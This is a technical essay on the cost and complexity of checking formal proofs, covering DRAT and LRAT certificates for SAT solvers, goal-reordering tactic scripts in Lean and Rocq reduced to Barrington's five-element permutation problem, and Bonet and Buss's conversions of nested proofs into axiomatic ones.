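To check x in the DRAT version, the checker assumes ¬x and searches the clauses until it finds that clause 1 forces y, which makes clause 2 false. The LRAT hints list these two clauses in this order, so the checker reads only those. For the empty clause, the hints list clause 5, which forces x, then clause 3, which forces y, and then clause 4, which is now false. Read backwards, the hints also give a chain of resolutions. Resolving clauses 4 and 3 gives ¬x, and resolving ¬x with clause 5 gives the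 empty clause. An explicit resolution proof needs two records for this step.

The search is trivial with four clauses, but Cruz-Filipe and colleagues point out that a single step in a real proof can require the checker to propagate thousands of values. DRAT checkers avoid rescanning the whole formula each time by using a technique from solvers. They watch two literals in every clause and revisit the clause only when one of the two becomes false.

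### How hard the search is

Van Gelder shows that checking even one RUP step is P-complete. The standard P-complete task, finding the last value in a spreadsheet of yes-or-no cells, translates directly into clauses. A cell c that is "yes" when a and b are both "yes" becomes

¬a∨¬b∨c,  a∨¬c,  b∨¬c.

Once a and b have values, propagation determines the value of c, then of each later cell through the last one, z. The RUP step "these inputs imply z" passes exactly when z is "yes".

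Ordered hints remove this difficulty. There doesn't seem to be a published circuit bound for hinted steps, but one follows if every hint except the last must fix a new variable. That variable is the only one in the hint clause that appears neither in the new clause nor in an earlier hint, and it takes the value that makes its literal true. A circuit can find all these values in parallel and then check that the other literals are false, so the check is in AC0.

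Van Gelder notes that the trace format lists the clauses a step needs, but not always in a usable order. If an unordered list may also contain clauses that the step doesn't need, it could include the whole formula, and the checker would have to use ordinary unit propagation.

### Naming the premises but leaving out the clause

Van Gelder also describes his %RPT format, which names each step's premises but leaves out the derived clause, so the checker has to rebuild it. Each step consists of four integers: the step's number, the variable to resolve on, and the numbers of the two premises. He sees little hope of checking this format in logarithmic space, because the rebuilt clauses don't fit in the working memory.

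The check is NL-complete, though this doesn't seem to be in the literature either. A literal from a given clause is still present in a later clause if some chain of steps connects the two without resolving that literal away. Looking for such a chain is the same path search as in dag-like natural deduction, with resolved literals in place of discharged assumptions, so the check is in NL.

The problem is as hard as any in NL, because deciding whether a directed graph without cycles has a path between two given vertices reduces to it. Each vertex gets a variable. If edges lead into vertex v from u and w, the proof derives the clause for v by resolving the given clause ¬u∨¬w∨v with the clauses for u and w. The starting vertex s has the given clause s∨q, and these steps carry the literal q into the clause for every vertex reachable from s. Resolving the destination's clause with the negation of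 its variable leaves q if there is a path and the empty clause if there is none.

Rebuilding the clauses can be faster than reading them. On the 27 benchmarks in Van Gelder's comparison, a checker that rebuilt clauses from lists of premises took at most 23 seconds per proof, while his checker for explicit proofs took up to 397 seconds. The lists were usually about one percent of the size of the explicit proofs, so the computer had far less to write to disk and read back. However, all the rebuilt clauses have to fit in memory.

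Logicians have left out conclusions in the same way since the 1950s, when Carew Meredith began to record only which two lines modus ponens combines. If the lines are patterns such as axioms, the rule first makes them fit together with the most general substitution that works. Meredith's rule is known as condensed detachment, and its sign is D. With 1 for A→(B→A) and 2 for (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C)), the string DD211 is a complete proof of A→A:

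- D21 fits axiom 1 to the first half of axiom 2. This makes C the same as A and leaves (A→B)→(A→A).
- The outer D fits axiom 1 to A→B, which leaves A→A.

The omitted formulas can be very long. If A→(A→A) is available, a single step turns any formula F into F→F, so twenty steps make a formula about a million times longer. A checker can store each repeated part just once, but it still has to find the substitutions. Cynthia Dwork, Paris Kanellakis and John Mitchell proved in 1984 that deciding whether a suitable substitution exists is P-complete. Resolution on clauses avoids this problem because it involves no substitution.

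### What missing references cost in practice

Van Gelder tested the effect of missing references on 12 industrial problems from a 2007 competition. A solver wrote each proof as clauses with their premises, and a script removed the premises to produce a RUP version. One program expanded the version with premises into an explicit resolution proof, and another expanded the RUP version. With premises, all 12 expansions took 44 minutes of processor time. Without them, the work took 2,735 minutes, and the program ran out of memory on one proof. For one problem, expanding the RUP version gave a proof about 110 times as long as expanding the version with premises, because a program that finds its own premises can choose much worse ones than the solver used. On the three easiest problems, however, the RUP expansions were shorter.

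The missing references probably account for only part of the 62-fold difference in time, because the faster program was a mature tool tuned to that particular solver and the slower one was an unoptimized prototype.

Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023), in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, made a cleaner comparison. They ran the solver CaDiCaL on 127 unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT Competition and certified the answers in three ways:

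- The solver writes DRAT, and a separate program, DRAT-trim, searches for the hints.
- The solver writes FRAT, a format by Mario Carneiro and Marijn Heule in which a step may have hints or not, and a converter fills the gaps.
- The solver writes LRAT directly.

Compared with solving without producing a proof, the average overhead was 180% for DRAT (the competition's method), 125% for FRAT and 30% for LRAT. At those rates, a problem that takes 1,000 seconds to solve would take 2,800, 2,250 or 1,300 seconds with a certificate. The same formally verified program checked the resulting LRAT proof in each case, so most of the difference comes from how each method produced the hints.

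The FRAT figure is the least reliable. Pollitt and colleagues moved older FRAT code to a newer version of the solver without fixing its known problems, and on one family of formulas the conversion did not finish. When they reran one of these formulas on a faster computer, converting its 400-megabyte FRAT file took nearly ten hours.

Recording the hints takes the solver little extra time, because it has just used those clauses to learn the new one. Writing LRAT instead of DRAT slowed CaDiCaL by about 5%. The main obstacle was programming effort, since every technique in the solver needed its own code for producing hints. A solver that writes DRAT only has to print the clauses it already stores.

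Hints also make it easy to shorten a proof. A program can start at the empty clause, follow the hints backwards and delete every clause it doesn't reach. This often cut the proofs to between a third and a half of their original size, and in one family of sudoku problems to about one percent.

Removing the search helped make verified checkers fast enough to use. In *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs*, Heule, Hunt and colleagues describe a proof that took their original verified checker about a week and its successor under three seconds. The hints that replaced the search account for only part of this speedup, because the new checker also had better data structures and supported deletions.

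The program that searches for the hints does not need to be trusted, because the final check catches its mistakes. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had DRAT-trim convert 225 proofs, and their verified checker rejected 11 of the results. They inspected the smallest of these by hand and confirmed that they were invalid. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) reports soundness defects in three proof checkers, including DRAT-trim.

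### Checking a proof while the solver writes it

If a solver writes its own hints, a checker can read the proof as the solver produces it. A DRAT proof has to be stored before conversion, because the usual converters work backwards from its end. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) presents a tool that feeds an LRAT proof straight from the solver into the proof assistant Lean. If the check succeeds, the result is a Lean theorem that the formula is unsatisfiable, and other Lean proofs can use that theorem.

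The largest test concerned the theorem in *Happy Ending* (Heule and Scheucher, 2024) that among any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, some six form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Szeider solved the problem again in 312,418 separate cases, and Lean checked all 174 terabytes of proof without storing any of it. This run didn't produce the theorem itself, because an early version of the tool gave all the streams the same name, so the facts Lean recorded about them contradicted one another. The corrected tool completed a 25.9-terabyte proof of a different theorem, that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to 312 in red and blue contains three equally spaced red numbers or 18 equally spaced blue ones.

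Deletions mark the clauses that no later line will cite, so the checker can drop them and use less memory. In a 491-gigabyte proof, at most 0.2% of the added clauses were active at once. Lean needed 23 gigabytes of memory to check it. Regularly clearing the empty slots left by deleted clauses reduced this to 3.67 gigabytes but increased processor time by 45%. Checking is also generally slower inside Lean. On a 276-megabyte proof, it took about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker outside Lean.

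### A rule that depends on every active clause

A RUP step remains correct if the formula gains more clauses, so a checker may ignore deletions or check the steps in any order. Philipp's verified checker, which AI agents wrote, uses this to check RUP steps in parallel. With eight threads, it was faster than the fastest unverified checker, but when it reaches a RAT step, it goes back to checking the proof in sequence.

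The RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology) rule lets a proof add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, as long as adding it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. This is useful for breaking symmetries. For instance, if red and blue are interchangeable in a colouring problem, the proof can add a clause that makes the first point red.

When a proof adds a clause C by this rule, one literal p of C serves as the pivot. For every active clause D that contains ¬p, the checker combines C with the other literals of D, and the combined clause must pass the RUP test.

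To see why this is safe, take values that satisfy all the active clauses but make C false, and change the value of p's variable so that p, and therefore C, becomes true. The only clauses that could have become false are those that contain ¬p. For each such clause D, the combined clause was true before the change and C was false, so one of D's other literals was true and remains true.

Suppose the active clauses are x∨y and ¬z. A proof may not add z, because the clause ¬z contains the negated pivot and the RUP test fails. If the proof deletes ¬z first, it may add z, because no active clause contains ¬z and there is nothing left to test.

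For a RAT step, LRAT gives hints for every clause that contains the negated pivot, but the checker must also confirm that no such clause is missing. This requires looking through all the active clauses, so a RAT step can't be checked locally even when it lists everything it uses. According to Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, the worst-case time to check a proof of n lines grows like n² log n. A circuit can examine all the clauses at once, so the check is still in AC0 by the same reasoning as for hinted RUP steps, but the circuit needs many more gates.

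RAT steps are rare in ordinary solver output. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues chose a solver that produces unusually many of them, yet RAT steps still made up less than one percent of 381 million lines. Pollitt and colleagues report that no top solver in the two preceding competitions used RAT reasoning. Such reasoning matters more when symmetry plays a large part. In one of Szeider's case studies, the symmetry-breaking part of the proof, which relies on RAT, took 180 of the import's 199 processor hours.

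### Disagreement about deleted unit clauses

Because of RAT, solvers and checkers need to agree on which clauses are active, and for years they didn't. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo (2020), in *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken*, trace the disagreement to unit deletions. These remove a clause that currently forces a value, meaning one of its literals is true and the rest are false.

A DRAT checker saves time by carrying forced values over from one step to the next. If it applied a unit deletion, it might have to withdraw a value and everything that followed from it, which disrupts the data structures that make propagation fast. The standard checkers therefore ignore unit deletions, although these count under the definition of DRAT. In the example with z, such a checker keeps ¬z and rejects a step that is valid under the definition.

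The reverse case is far more common. Suppose a solver has the clauses x and x∨y. Many solvers descended from MiniSat delete both clauses once x is true, but keep using the value of x. If a checker carries out both deletions, it can no longer use the fact that x is true and may reject later steps that rely on it. Ignoring the deletion of x lets the checker accept those steps.

Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo wrote a checker that performs every deletion and ran it on proofs from solvers in the 2018 competition. It rejected 2,762 of the 3,605 proofs, or 77%. These rejections don't mean the solvers' answers were wrong. A checker that ignores unit deletions is also sound, because it applies the RAT rule to the clauses it has kept.

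A rejection rate this high could also have come from a bug in the new checker, so the checker writes a short certificate for each rejection. For a failed RUP test, the certificate lists the values assigned when propagation stopped. A simple program then confirms that every active clause has either a true literal or at least two literals without a value, so propagation can derive nothing more. For the RAT rule, the certificate also lists, for each possible pivot, a clause on which the test fails. A separate program confirmed all 2,762 rejections.

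Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo provide small patches that stop MiniSat and a related solver from writing these deletions. Both kinds of checker accept the resulting proofs. Obeying the deletions is also practical, since it never more than doubled the checking time on their benchmarks.

LRAT checkers avoid the problem because they don't carry values over between steps. If a step needs x to be true, one of its hints must cite an active clause that forces x. So if a converter ignores a unit deletion while searching for hints, it must also leave that deletion out of the LRAT file. Otherwise, a later hint may cite a deleted clause.

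## Checking scripts whose commands change a hidden state

A DRAT proof leaves out the premises but states each clause it adds. Users of the proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) usually write tactic scripts, which leave out most of the statements too. A tactic is a command that changes a proof state, and the script lists only these commands. Lean's *Tactic Proofs* describes the state as an ordered list of goals. Each goal has a statement to prove and a context of variables and hypotheses that the proof may use. A command normally acts on the first goal, either proving it or replacing it with new ones. The next command starts from the resulting list, and the proof is complete when the list is empty.

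None of these goals appears in the file. According to Coq's *Proof mode*, Rocq displays the state to a user who steps through the script, but not when it compiles a whole file.

### A six-command script

This Lean script proves p→(q→(p∧q)). Only the commands are in the script, and the two columns on the right show the hidden state after each one:

```
     command            hypotheses       goals, in order
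     (start)            none             p→(q→(p∧q))
1    intro h1           h1: p            q→(p∧q)
2    intro h2           h1: p, h2: q     p∧q
3    apply And.intro    h1: p, h2: q     p ; q
4    rotate_left        h1: p, h2: q     q ; p
5    exact h2           h1: p, h2: q     p
6    exact h1                            none
```

The command `intro` turns the first half of a conditional into a hypothesis, much like opening a subproof in Fitch's notation. Lean's *Tactic Reference* explains that `apply` matches the goal against the conclusion of a known result and leaves the premises as new goals. The known result used here is that p and q together give p∧q, so the new goals are p and q. `rotate_left` moves the first goal to the end of the list, and `exact` closes the first goal with the hypothesis it names.

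A checker can't look up what h1 and h2 stand for, even though the names look like line references. It has to run commands 1 and 2 to determine that h2 is q, and commands 3 and 4 to determine that q is the goal h2 has to prove.

### Why an edit can break a distant command

Suppose the author swaps commands 1 and 2. Now h2 proves p and h1 proves q. Commands 3 and 4 still succeed, and the error appears only at command 5, where the goal is q but h2 proves p. If the author instead deletes command 4, command 5 also fails, because the first goal is then p while h2 still proves q. But if the author makes both edits, the script works again. Whether an edit is safe therefore depends on the rest of the script, and in a long script the error can appear hundreds of lines from its cause.

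Replacing both `exact` commands with `assumption`, which searches the hypotheses for one that fits, would keep the script working after any of these edits. The checker would then have to do a search, as checkers do for SAT proofs that leave out their hints.

Goals can also affect one another. To prove that there is a number n with n = 3 and n < 5, a Rocq user can leave n open and work on the two conditions as separate goals. Proving n = 3 first fixes n, and the other goal becomes 3 < 5. If the script instead starts with n < 5, and a command proves it by choosing n = 4, the remaining goal is 4 = 3, which is false.

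Scripts can also break when they rely on names that the software chooses. A Rocq script may refer to a hypothesis by an automatic name such as H0, which a later version of Rocq may assign differently. Coq's manual describes a setting that deliberately changes these names so that users can find the proofs that rely on them. Lean avoids the problem by default. Lean's *The Tactic Language* explains that a script can't refer to an automatically named hypothesis until the user gives it a name.

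### Rearranging five objects

Even if the commands only reorder goals, the difficulty of working out a hidden state without running them one by one leads to a well-studied problem, the word problem for permutations of five objects. Given five cups in a row and a list of instructions that each rearrange them, the problem is to find where the cups end up or, in its yes-or-no form, whether they are all back where they started.

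One pass through the list is enough, since there are only 120 possible arrangements. A circuit can also combine each pair of neighbouring instructions into one rearrangement, halving the list at every level. A list of 1,000 instructions takes ten levels, and the number of levels grows logarithmically with the length of the list, so the problem is in NC1.

It is also as hard as any problem in NC1. This follows from a theorem in Barrington's *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986) about programs that read input bits one at a time and store only which of five states they are in. Barrington proved that polynomial-size programs of this kind can solve exactly the problems in NC1, which refuted a conjecture of Borodin and colleagues. The programs in the proof consist of instructions like "if x is true, rearrange the cups this way", and the final arrangement gives the answer.

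The key is to compute "x and y". The blog Computational Complexity (2008) gives two rearrangements that work. The first, σ, moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, the one in 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1. The second, τ, moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1. The program is:

1. If x is true, do σ.
2. If y is true, do τ.
3. If x is true, undo σ.
4. If y is true, undo τ.

If x is false, only τ and its reversal remain, and they cancel. If y is false, σ and its reversal cancel. If both are true, the cups move like this:

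```
start       a b c d e
σ           e a b c d
τ           a c e d b
undo σ      c e d b a
undo τ      d c a e b
```

The result moves every cup and is again a single cycle through all five places, so it can serve as σ or τ in a program for a larger formula. "Not" needs only one extra fixed rearrangement, and we can build "or" from "and" and "not". Each level of nesting makes the program at most four times as long, so ten levels take up to about a million instructions, and a formula of logarithmic depth takes polynomially many.

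The method fails with four cups because combining rearrangements in this do-and-undo pattern, and then combining the results in the same way, eventually leaves every cup where it was. Group theorists call such a group of rearrangements solvable, and fixed-depth circuits with counting gates can compute its products. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that the word problem of every fixed finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete.

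### From cups to goals

Proof assistants have commands that reorder goals. In Rocq, `swap i j` exchanges two goals, `cycle n` moves the first n goals to the end, and the prefix `all:` applies either command to the whole list. Lean has rotations in both directions, and its library Batteries adds a command that exchanges the first two goals. Together these can produce every order. HOL's *Tactical.ROTATE_LT* notes that HOL's commands can do so too. In Isabelle, `defer` moves a goal to the end and `prefer` moves one to the front.

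The following reduction combines these commands with Barrington's theorem, and no published source seems to contain it. Take five unrelated statements a, b, c, d and e. The hypotheses ha to he state them one by one, and the theorem to prove is that all five hold together. In Rocq, the script could be:

```
command              goals, in order
repeat split.        a b c d e
all: swap 1 2.       b a c d e
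all: cycle 2.        c d e b a
all: swap 3 4.       c d b e a
all: cycle 2.        b e a c d
exact hb.            e a c d
all: assumption.     none
```

The command `exact hb` succeeds only if b is in front. The last command then closes the other goals in any order, so the script is correct exactly when the four rearrangements together bring b to the front. A reader can check this by hand by following only b, which starts in place 2 and moves to places 1, 4, 3 and finally 1.

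Without the first swap, the order before `exact hb` would be a, e, b, c, d, and the command would fail. All the commands in between would still succeed.

Any list of permutations of five objects can be translated into such a script. Each permutation takes at most four swaps, so it becomes a block of four commands. `cycle 5` fills any unused places in the block, because it leaves five goals in the same order. The translation needs only a fixed table of 120 blocks, so an AC0 circuit can do it.

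Barrington's construction gives lists of rearrangements whose product either leaves everything in place or is one known cycle through all five places. The position of a single goal distinguishes the two outcomes. In the program for "x and y", for example, d comes to the front exactly when x and y are both true. If we write the rearrangements for given values of x and y as goal commands and add `exact hd`, the script is correct exactly when both are true. Checking these scripts is therefore NC1-hard. It is also in NC1, because a circuit can combine the commands in pairs, so the problem is NC1-complete.

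### Why counting is not enough

Counting is enough to check nested scope in parallel, but it doesn't determine the order of the goals. Swapping the second and third rearrangements in the Rocq script leaves the count of each command unchanged, but it puts e in front, so `exact hb` fails.

A cleverer fixed-depth circuit with counting gates might get around this, but if it could check all these scripts, it could also solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the two classes as widely believed to be different, and names composition in certain non-solvable groups as a candidate for proving that they differ. *Ceiling of a Task* adds that if such circuits fail on some list of every sufficiently large length, then products of random even permutations are hard for them too, so the difficulty wouldn't be confined to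 specially built lists.

The problem page *TC0 wires* still listed the question as open in August 2026. It also describes a modest lower bound on evaluating nested formulas that would be enough to settle it. Behle, Krebs and colleagues, in *Low uniform versions of NC1*, name this problem and the word problem as the two major NC1-complete problems. The bound is that, for some fixed ε above zero, circuits of every constant depth need n^(1+ε) wires to evaluate a formula of length n. With ε = 0.1 and a million input bits, that is only about four million wires. The known bounds for parity (whether the number of ones is odd) get weaker as the depth increases, and at depth five they give about 1.2 million wires, ignoring constant factors.

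### What this means for real scripts

The reduction has little bearing on how long a proof assistant takes to check a script. Lean and Rocq run the commands in order, and keeping track of five goals takes almost no time per command. Sequential checking is a problem only for a checker whose depth can't grow with the script.

Real scripts also rarely reorder goals at length. People usually prove goals in the order they appear, or mark each one with a bullet, which restricts the following commands to that goal until it is proved. Lean's manual recommends bullets whenever a command leaves more than one new goal, partly because they keep the effects of an edit local. The proof in Rocq's example would still work without its bullets, but they let the software report an unfinished goal where it occurs.

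Ordinary tactics can be much harder to follow than a swap. For example, Lean's `repeat` runs another tactic until it fails, which may never happen. For scripts that use such commands, the reduction gives only a lower bound on the difficulty. In practice, a checker has to replay the script or check the proof term that Lean or Rocq builds from it.

Writing down even a little of the state can remove the difficulty. In Lean, `show b` finds the first goal that matches b and moves it to the front. With this command just before `exact hb`, the Lean version of the five-goal script would be correct however the earlier commands rearranged the goals. In a Lean community (2022) chat discussion, Joachim Breitner asked whether `show` would break if the goals changed order, and Johan Commelin replied that it picks the right goal as long as that goal still exists.

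Printing the complete state after every command lets a checker verify each step locally. In the tables above, it can compare each row with the one before it, without multiplying permutations. For swaps and rotations, this comparison is in AC0. However, printing the state makes the log longer. If five goals take 200 characters each, the printed state adds about 1,000 characters per command, while a command like `all: swap 1 2.` has 14.

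Rocq's usual display leaves out too much for this purpose. It shows the hypotheses of only the first goal, and it can hide goals that other steps are expected to settle. Its option for highlighting changes between steps would not help either, because it doesn't treat a reordering such as `all: swap 1 2` as a change to the proof.

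## Converting nested proofs into proofs with self-contained lines

A program can rewrite a proof so that no subproofs remain. Every line then includes its own assumptions, so the checker doesn't have to work out which ones are in force. The method comes from the deduction theorem: if B can be proved from the assumption A, then A→B can be proved without that assumption. The usual proof of this theorem is a procedure that puts "A→" in front of every line and then adds lines until each step is valid again.

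### Removing one subproof

The innermost subproof of the running example assumes p and derives q and then r, using p→q and q→r from outside. With "p→" in front, its three lines become p→p, p→q and p→r. The last of these is what the discharge step used to conclude, so that step can go. The gaps between the new lines can be filled with modus ponens and two axiom patterns, A→(B→A) and (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C)):

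- The assumption A becomes A→A, which takes five lines to prove.
- If C is an axiom or a line from outside the subproof, A→C takes two extra lines, namely C→(A→C) and a modus ponens step.
- If D came from C and C→D, then A→C and A→(C→D) are already there. The second axiom pattern and two modus ponens steps lead to A→D, which makes three lines.

For this subproof, p→p takes five lines, and p→q and p→r take five each, counting the two that bring in an outside line. Fifteen lines therefore replace the original four. But the first ten only derive p→q, which the proof already had as line 1. Without them, the result is:

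```
1  p→q                            assumption
2  q→r                            assumption
3  (q→r)→(p→(q→r))                first axiom
4  p→(q→r)                        →E 2, 3
5  (p→(q→r))→((p→q)→(p→r))        second axiom
6  (p→q)→(p→r)                    →E 4, 5
7  p→r                            →E 1, 6
```

This is one line more than before. Removing the other two subproofs with similar shortcuts gives the fifteen-line axiomatic proof of the theorem.

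A proof of n lines becomes a proof of at most c·n lines, where c depends on the axioms. Bonet and Buss give c = 5 for the axioms in Stephen Kleene's textbook.

### Removing several assumptions at once

The procedure handles a second assumption by converting the longer proof that the first pass produced. A modus ponens step becomes three lines after one pass, nine after two and 3^m after m passes. With ten assumptions, a single step becomes 59,049 lines, so a 1,000-line proof could grow to about 59 million lines.

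If all the assumptions are open from the beginning of the proof to the end, one pass is enough. Bonet and Buss first join the assumptions with "and":

1. Assume A1∧A2∧…∧Am as a single formula.
2. Derive A1, A2 and so on from it.
3. Carry out the original proof of B.
4. Remove the single assumption, which gives (A1∧…∧Am)→B.
5. Regroup this into A1→(A2→(…→(Am→B))).

Steps 2 and 5 take a number of lines proportional to m, so the whole proof has O(n+m) lines, meaning at most a fixed multiple of n+m. For a 1,000-line proof with ten assumptions, splitting the conjunction takes 36 lines. The single pass then roughly triples the total, to about 3,100 lines before the regrouping.

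### Bringing an outer line into an inner context

Nested subproofs are harder because the context changes along the way. Bonet and Buss turn each line into "the conjunction of its context implies its formula". Write K1 for p→q, K2 for K1∧(q→r), and K3 for K2∧p. The running example becomes:

```
1  K1→(p→q)
2  K2→(q→r)
3  K3→p
4  K3→q
5  K3→r
6  K2→(p→r)
7  K1→((q→r)→(p→r))
```

Since K1 is p→q, line 7 is already the theorem. Metamath, a proof language without subproofs, uses lines of a similar form.

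Axioms, assumptions and discharges each need only a fixed number of extra lines. Modus ponens steps that combine lines from different contexts can need many more. For example, line 4 uses line 1, which holds under K1, and line 3, which holds under K3. To use line 1 under K3, the proof needs K3→K1. K3→K2 and K2→K1 are axioms, because each drops the last part of a conjunction, and chaining them gives K3→K1. If 500 subproofs lie between the two contexts, the chain has 500 implications.

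Chaining separately for every citation could take on the order of m·n lines. Bonet and Buss avoid most of them by proving all the required links together, which they formulate as the serial transitive closure problem. It starts with a directed graph and a list of pairs of points to connect. Each step combines a connection from A to B with one from B to C to make one from A to C, and the aim is to connect all the pairs in as few steps as possible. Here the points are the contexts, which form a tree because every context except the empty one extends exactly one other context by one assumption.

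In a chain of nine contexts, from X0 (the innermost) to X8 (the outermost), the method first connects every context to the midpoint X4, then connects the contexts in each half to that half's midpoint, X2 or X6. These connections take eight steps in total. Any remaining pair then needs only one more step; for example, X1→X4 and X4→X7 give X1→X7. For a branching tree, the method picks a point that has at least half of the tree below it but less than half below any one of its branches. It connects this point to everything above and below it, then repeats the process on the pieces.

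With m assumptions, the shortcuts take at most m·log₂ m steps. Suppose a proof has 10,000 lines and 1,000 nested assumptions, and needs 20,000 links between contexts at random depths. The two contexts in each link are 333 levels apart on average, so separate chains would take about 6.7 million steps. The shortcuts reduce the total to about 30,000.

### How much subproofs can shorten a proof

Cutting the tree into much smaller pieces, and connecting them with the same method, improves the bound further. Bonet and Buss finally show that a nested proof of n lines has an axiomatic version of O(n·α(n)) lines, where α is the inverse of the Ackermann function. The Ackermann function grows extremely fast, so α grows extremely slowly. By their definition, α(n) is 3 for n from 4 to 65,535, and 4 for any longer proof that could exist in practice. In practice, subproofs therefore shorten a proof by at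 most a factor that is a small multiple of the constant hidden in the O.

Bonet and Buss (1995), in *On the serial transitive closure problem*, showed that their bound for trees is optimal up to a constant factor. This limits the method, but it doesn't prove that axiomatic proofs must be longer by a factor of α(n), since a conversion might avoid the closure problem.

If a proof may discharge its assumptions in any order, as in Suppes's style, the bound rises to O(n²). The contexts are then arbitrary sets and no longer form a tree. A modus ponens step may have to rearrange a conjunction of up to n assumptions, which takes O(n) lines, and a proof can have n such steps. Bonet and Buss left open whether the quadratic growth is necessary.

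Bonet and Buss's later journal article, *The deduction rule and linear and near-linear proof simulations* (1993), extends the near-linear bound to natural deduction. It also shows that an axiomatic proof of n lines can be converted into a tree-like proof with O(n log n) lines. This conversion has to reorganize the argument, because copying each shared line can make a proof exponentially longer.

*A Simulation of Natural Deduction and Gentzen Sequent Calculus* (2017) proves that dag-like Gentzen proofs are at most quadratically shorter than Fitch-style proofs and at most cubically shorter than proofs in Gentzen's sequent calculus.

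Kozhemiachenko (2024), in *Generalisation of proof simulation procedures for Frege systems*, shows that the method also works for proof by cases, even in some logics where the deduction theorem fails. One is Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false or halfway between. In this logic, "p and not p" is never fully true, so it entails every q, but "if p and not p, then q" is only half true when p is halfway and q is false. Writing the assumption twice, as A→(A→C), fixes this. Nested proofs by cases then still convert to proofs with O(n·α(n)) lines, while the bound for cases closed in any order becomes O(n² log n).

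### What counting lines leaves out

These bounds count lines, but the lines can become very long. Converting one modus ponens step produces three lines that together contain six copies of the assumption. Suppose the earlier 10,000-line proof has 1,000 assumptions of 20 characters each, and the other 9,000 lines are modus ponens steps. The conjunction of the assumptions has about 23,000 characters, so these steps alone fill about 1.2 gigabytes after the conversion. The original proof takes up half a megabyte and has roughly a third as many lines.

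This growth is still polynomial, but Kozhemiachenko notes that some translations between proof systems increase the number of symbols exponentially while increasing the number of steps only polynomially.

Abbreviations can keep the lines short, and an extended Frege system lets an author introduce a new letter for a long formula. Bonet and Buss point out that the minimum number of lines in a Frege proof of a theorem is polynomially related to the minimum number of symbols in an extended Frege proof of it. A line count therefore roughly measures how long a proof would be with abbreviations. In the 1.2-gigabyte example, a single letter could stand for the whole conjunction.

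Dependency sets are another kind of abbreviation, with line numbers in place of formulas. Halvorson's *Dependency and Scope* describes a conversion from Fitch's notation to Lemmon's that keeps every line in place and computes each line's set from the lines it cites. The conversion always works and adds no lines, though the sets take up space. Halvorson calls the sets redundant because a program can recompute them from the citations, and he sees their main purpose as making students work them out. But they also let a checker verify each line by looking only at that line and the lines it cites.

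Converting a Lemmon proof into a Fitch proof line by line can fail. A Lemmon proof may assume P, then Q, infer P∧Q, and discharge P before Q. In Fitch's notation, the subproof for Q would lie inside the one for P and would have to close first. Assuming Q before P fixes this example. When a proof can't be converted line by line, Halvorson's program unfolds it into a tree and builds a Fitch proof from that, but the tree can be exponentially larger than the original proof. By the quadratic bound, propositional proofs don't need such an expansion, at least if the Fitch proof may be organized differently from the original.

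Unfolding also causes problems with ∀I. In Halvorson's example, the converted proof generalizes from G(a) to "everything is G" inside a subproof that assumes F(a). Lemmon's rule allows the step because G(a) doesn't depend on F(a), but the stricter rule forbids it because a occurs in an open assumption. Replacing a with a different name in that part of the proof makes the step acceptable.

### Writing out the checker's own run

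The most general conversion turns a proof into a record of a polynomial-time checker's run on it, and works however the proof system handles assumptions. Beyersdorff and colleagues observed that such a record, from any polynomial-time checker, can itself serve as a proof, which an AC0 circuit can check.

To see how this works, take a checker that is a Turing machine, which has a tape of characters and a head that reads and changes one character at a time. The new proof lists the whole tape, the position of the head and the machine's internal state after every step. A circuit then tests three things:

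- The first entry is a correct starting position.
- Each entry follows from the one before. Only the characters next to the head can matter, and the rest of the tape must stay the same.
- The last entry shows the machine accepting.

It doesn't matter how intricate the original check was, because the record contains every intermediate result.

A complete record of a checker's run can be much longer than the proof it checks. If a checker takes ten million steps on a tape of 20,000 characters, the record has 200 billion characters, or 200 gigabytes, even if the original proof had only 10,000 characters.

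Line references can shorten the record considerably. The following version is derived here, not taken from a publication. Each entry gives only the machine's state, the head's position, the characters read and written, and the number of the step that last wrote to that position. The circuit looks up that step and checks that no step in between wrote to the same position. At 25 characters per entry, the record takes 250 megabytes. The check is still in AC0, but the circuit is larger because it compares every pair of steps.

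Beyersdorff and colleagues mainly ask whether proofs can be checked by even simpler circuits, which have fixed depth and only two inputs per gate (NC0). Such a circuit takes a proof and outputs the statement it proves, and each output bit can depend on only a fixed number of bits of the proof. This works for the problem of the rearranged cups if the proof lists the successive arrangements, because the circuit can then output the instruction that leads from each one to the next. It also works for a P-complete problem similar to the spreadsheet of yes-or-no cells, if the proof includes the value of every cell. But it fails for some very simple statements. No family of NC0 circuits outputs exactly the strings in which most bits are ones, however the proofs are written.

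### Proving a lemma once in DRAT

Flat proofs often repeat the same argument with different variables. A mathematician would prove a lemma and apply it wherever needed, but DRAT has no way to do this. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) describes DRATL, a new format that adds lemmas to DRAT, and provides a program, the elaborator, that expands DRATL proofs into ordinary DRAT.

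A DRATL lemma consists of premise clauses, conclusion clauses and a proof, all written in the lemma's own variables. Each application replaces those variables with literals from the problem. It can also add a qualifier Q, which turns every conclusion C into Q∨C. C then holds whenever all the literals in Q are false, so Q records a context, as A does in A→C.

Simply copying the lemma's proof for each application would undo the savings. The elaborator instead writes the proof once, for all applications together. It relies on the fact that DRAT proofs may introduce new variables as abbreviations. Suppose the proof applies a lemma about z1, z2, z3 and z4 to three groups of variables, a, b and c. The elaborator adds clauses that make the lemma's variables stand for the first group whose conclusions haven't all been established:

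```
situation                                 z1 to z4 stand for
some conclusion for a is false            a1 to a4
all hold for a, but not all for b         b1 to b4
all hold for a and b                      c1 to c4
```

The lemma's proof then shows that the conclusions hold for whichever group the variables stand for. So no group can be the first to fail, and the proof may add the conclusions for all three.

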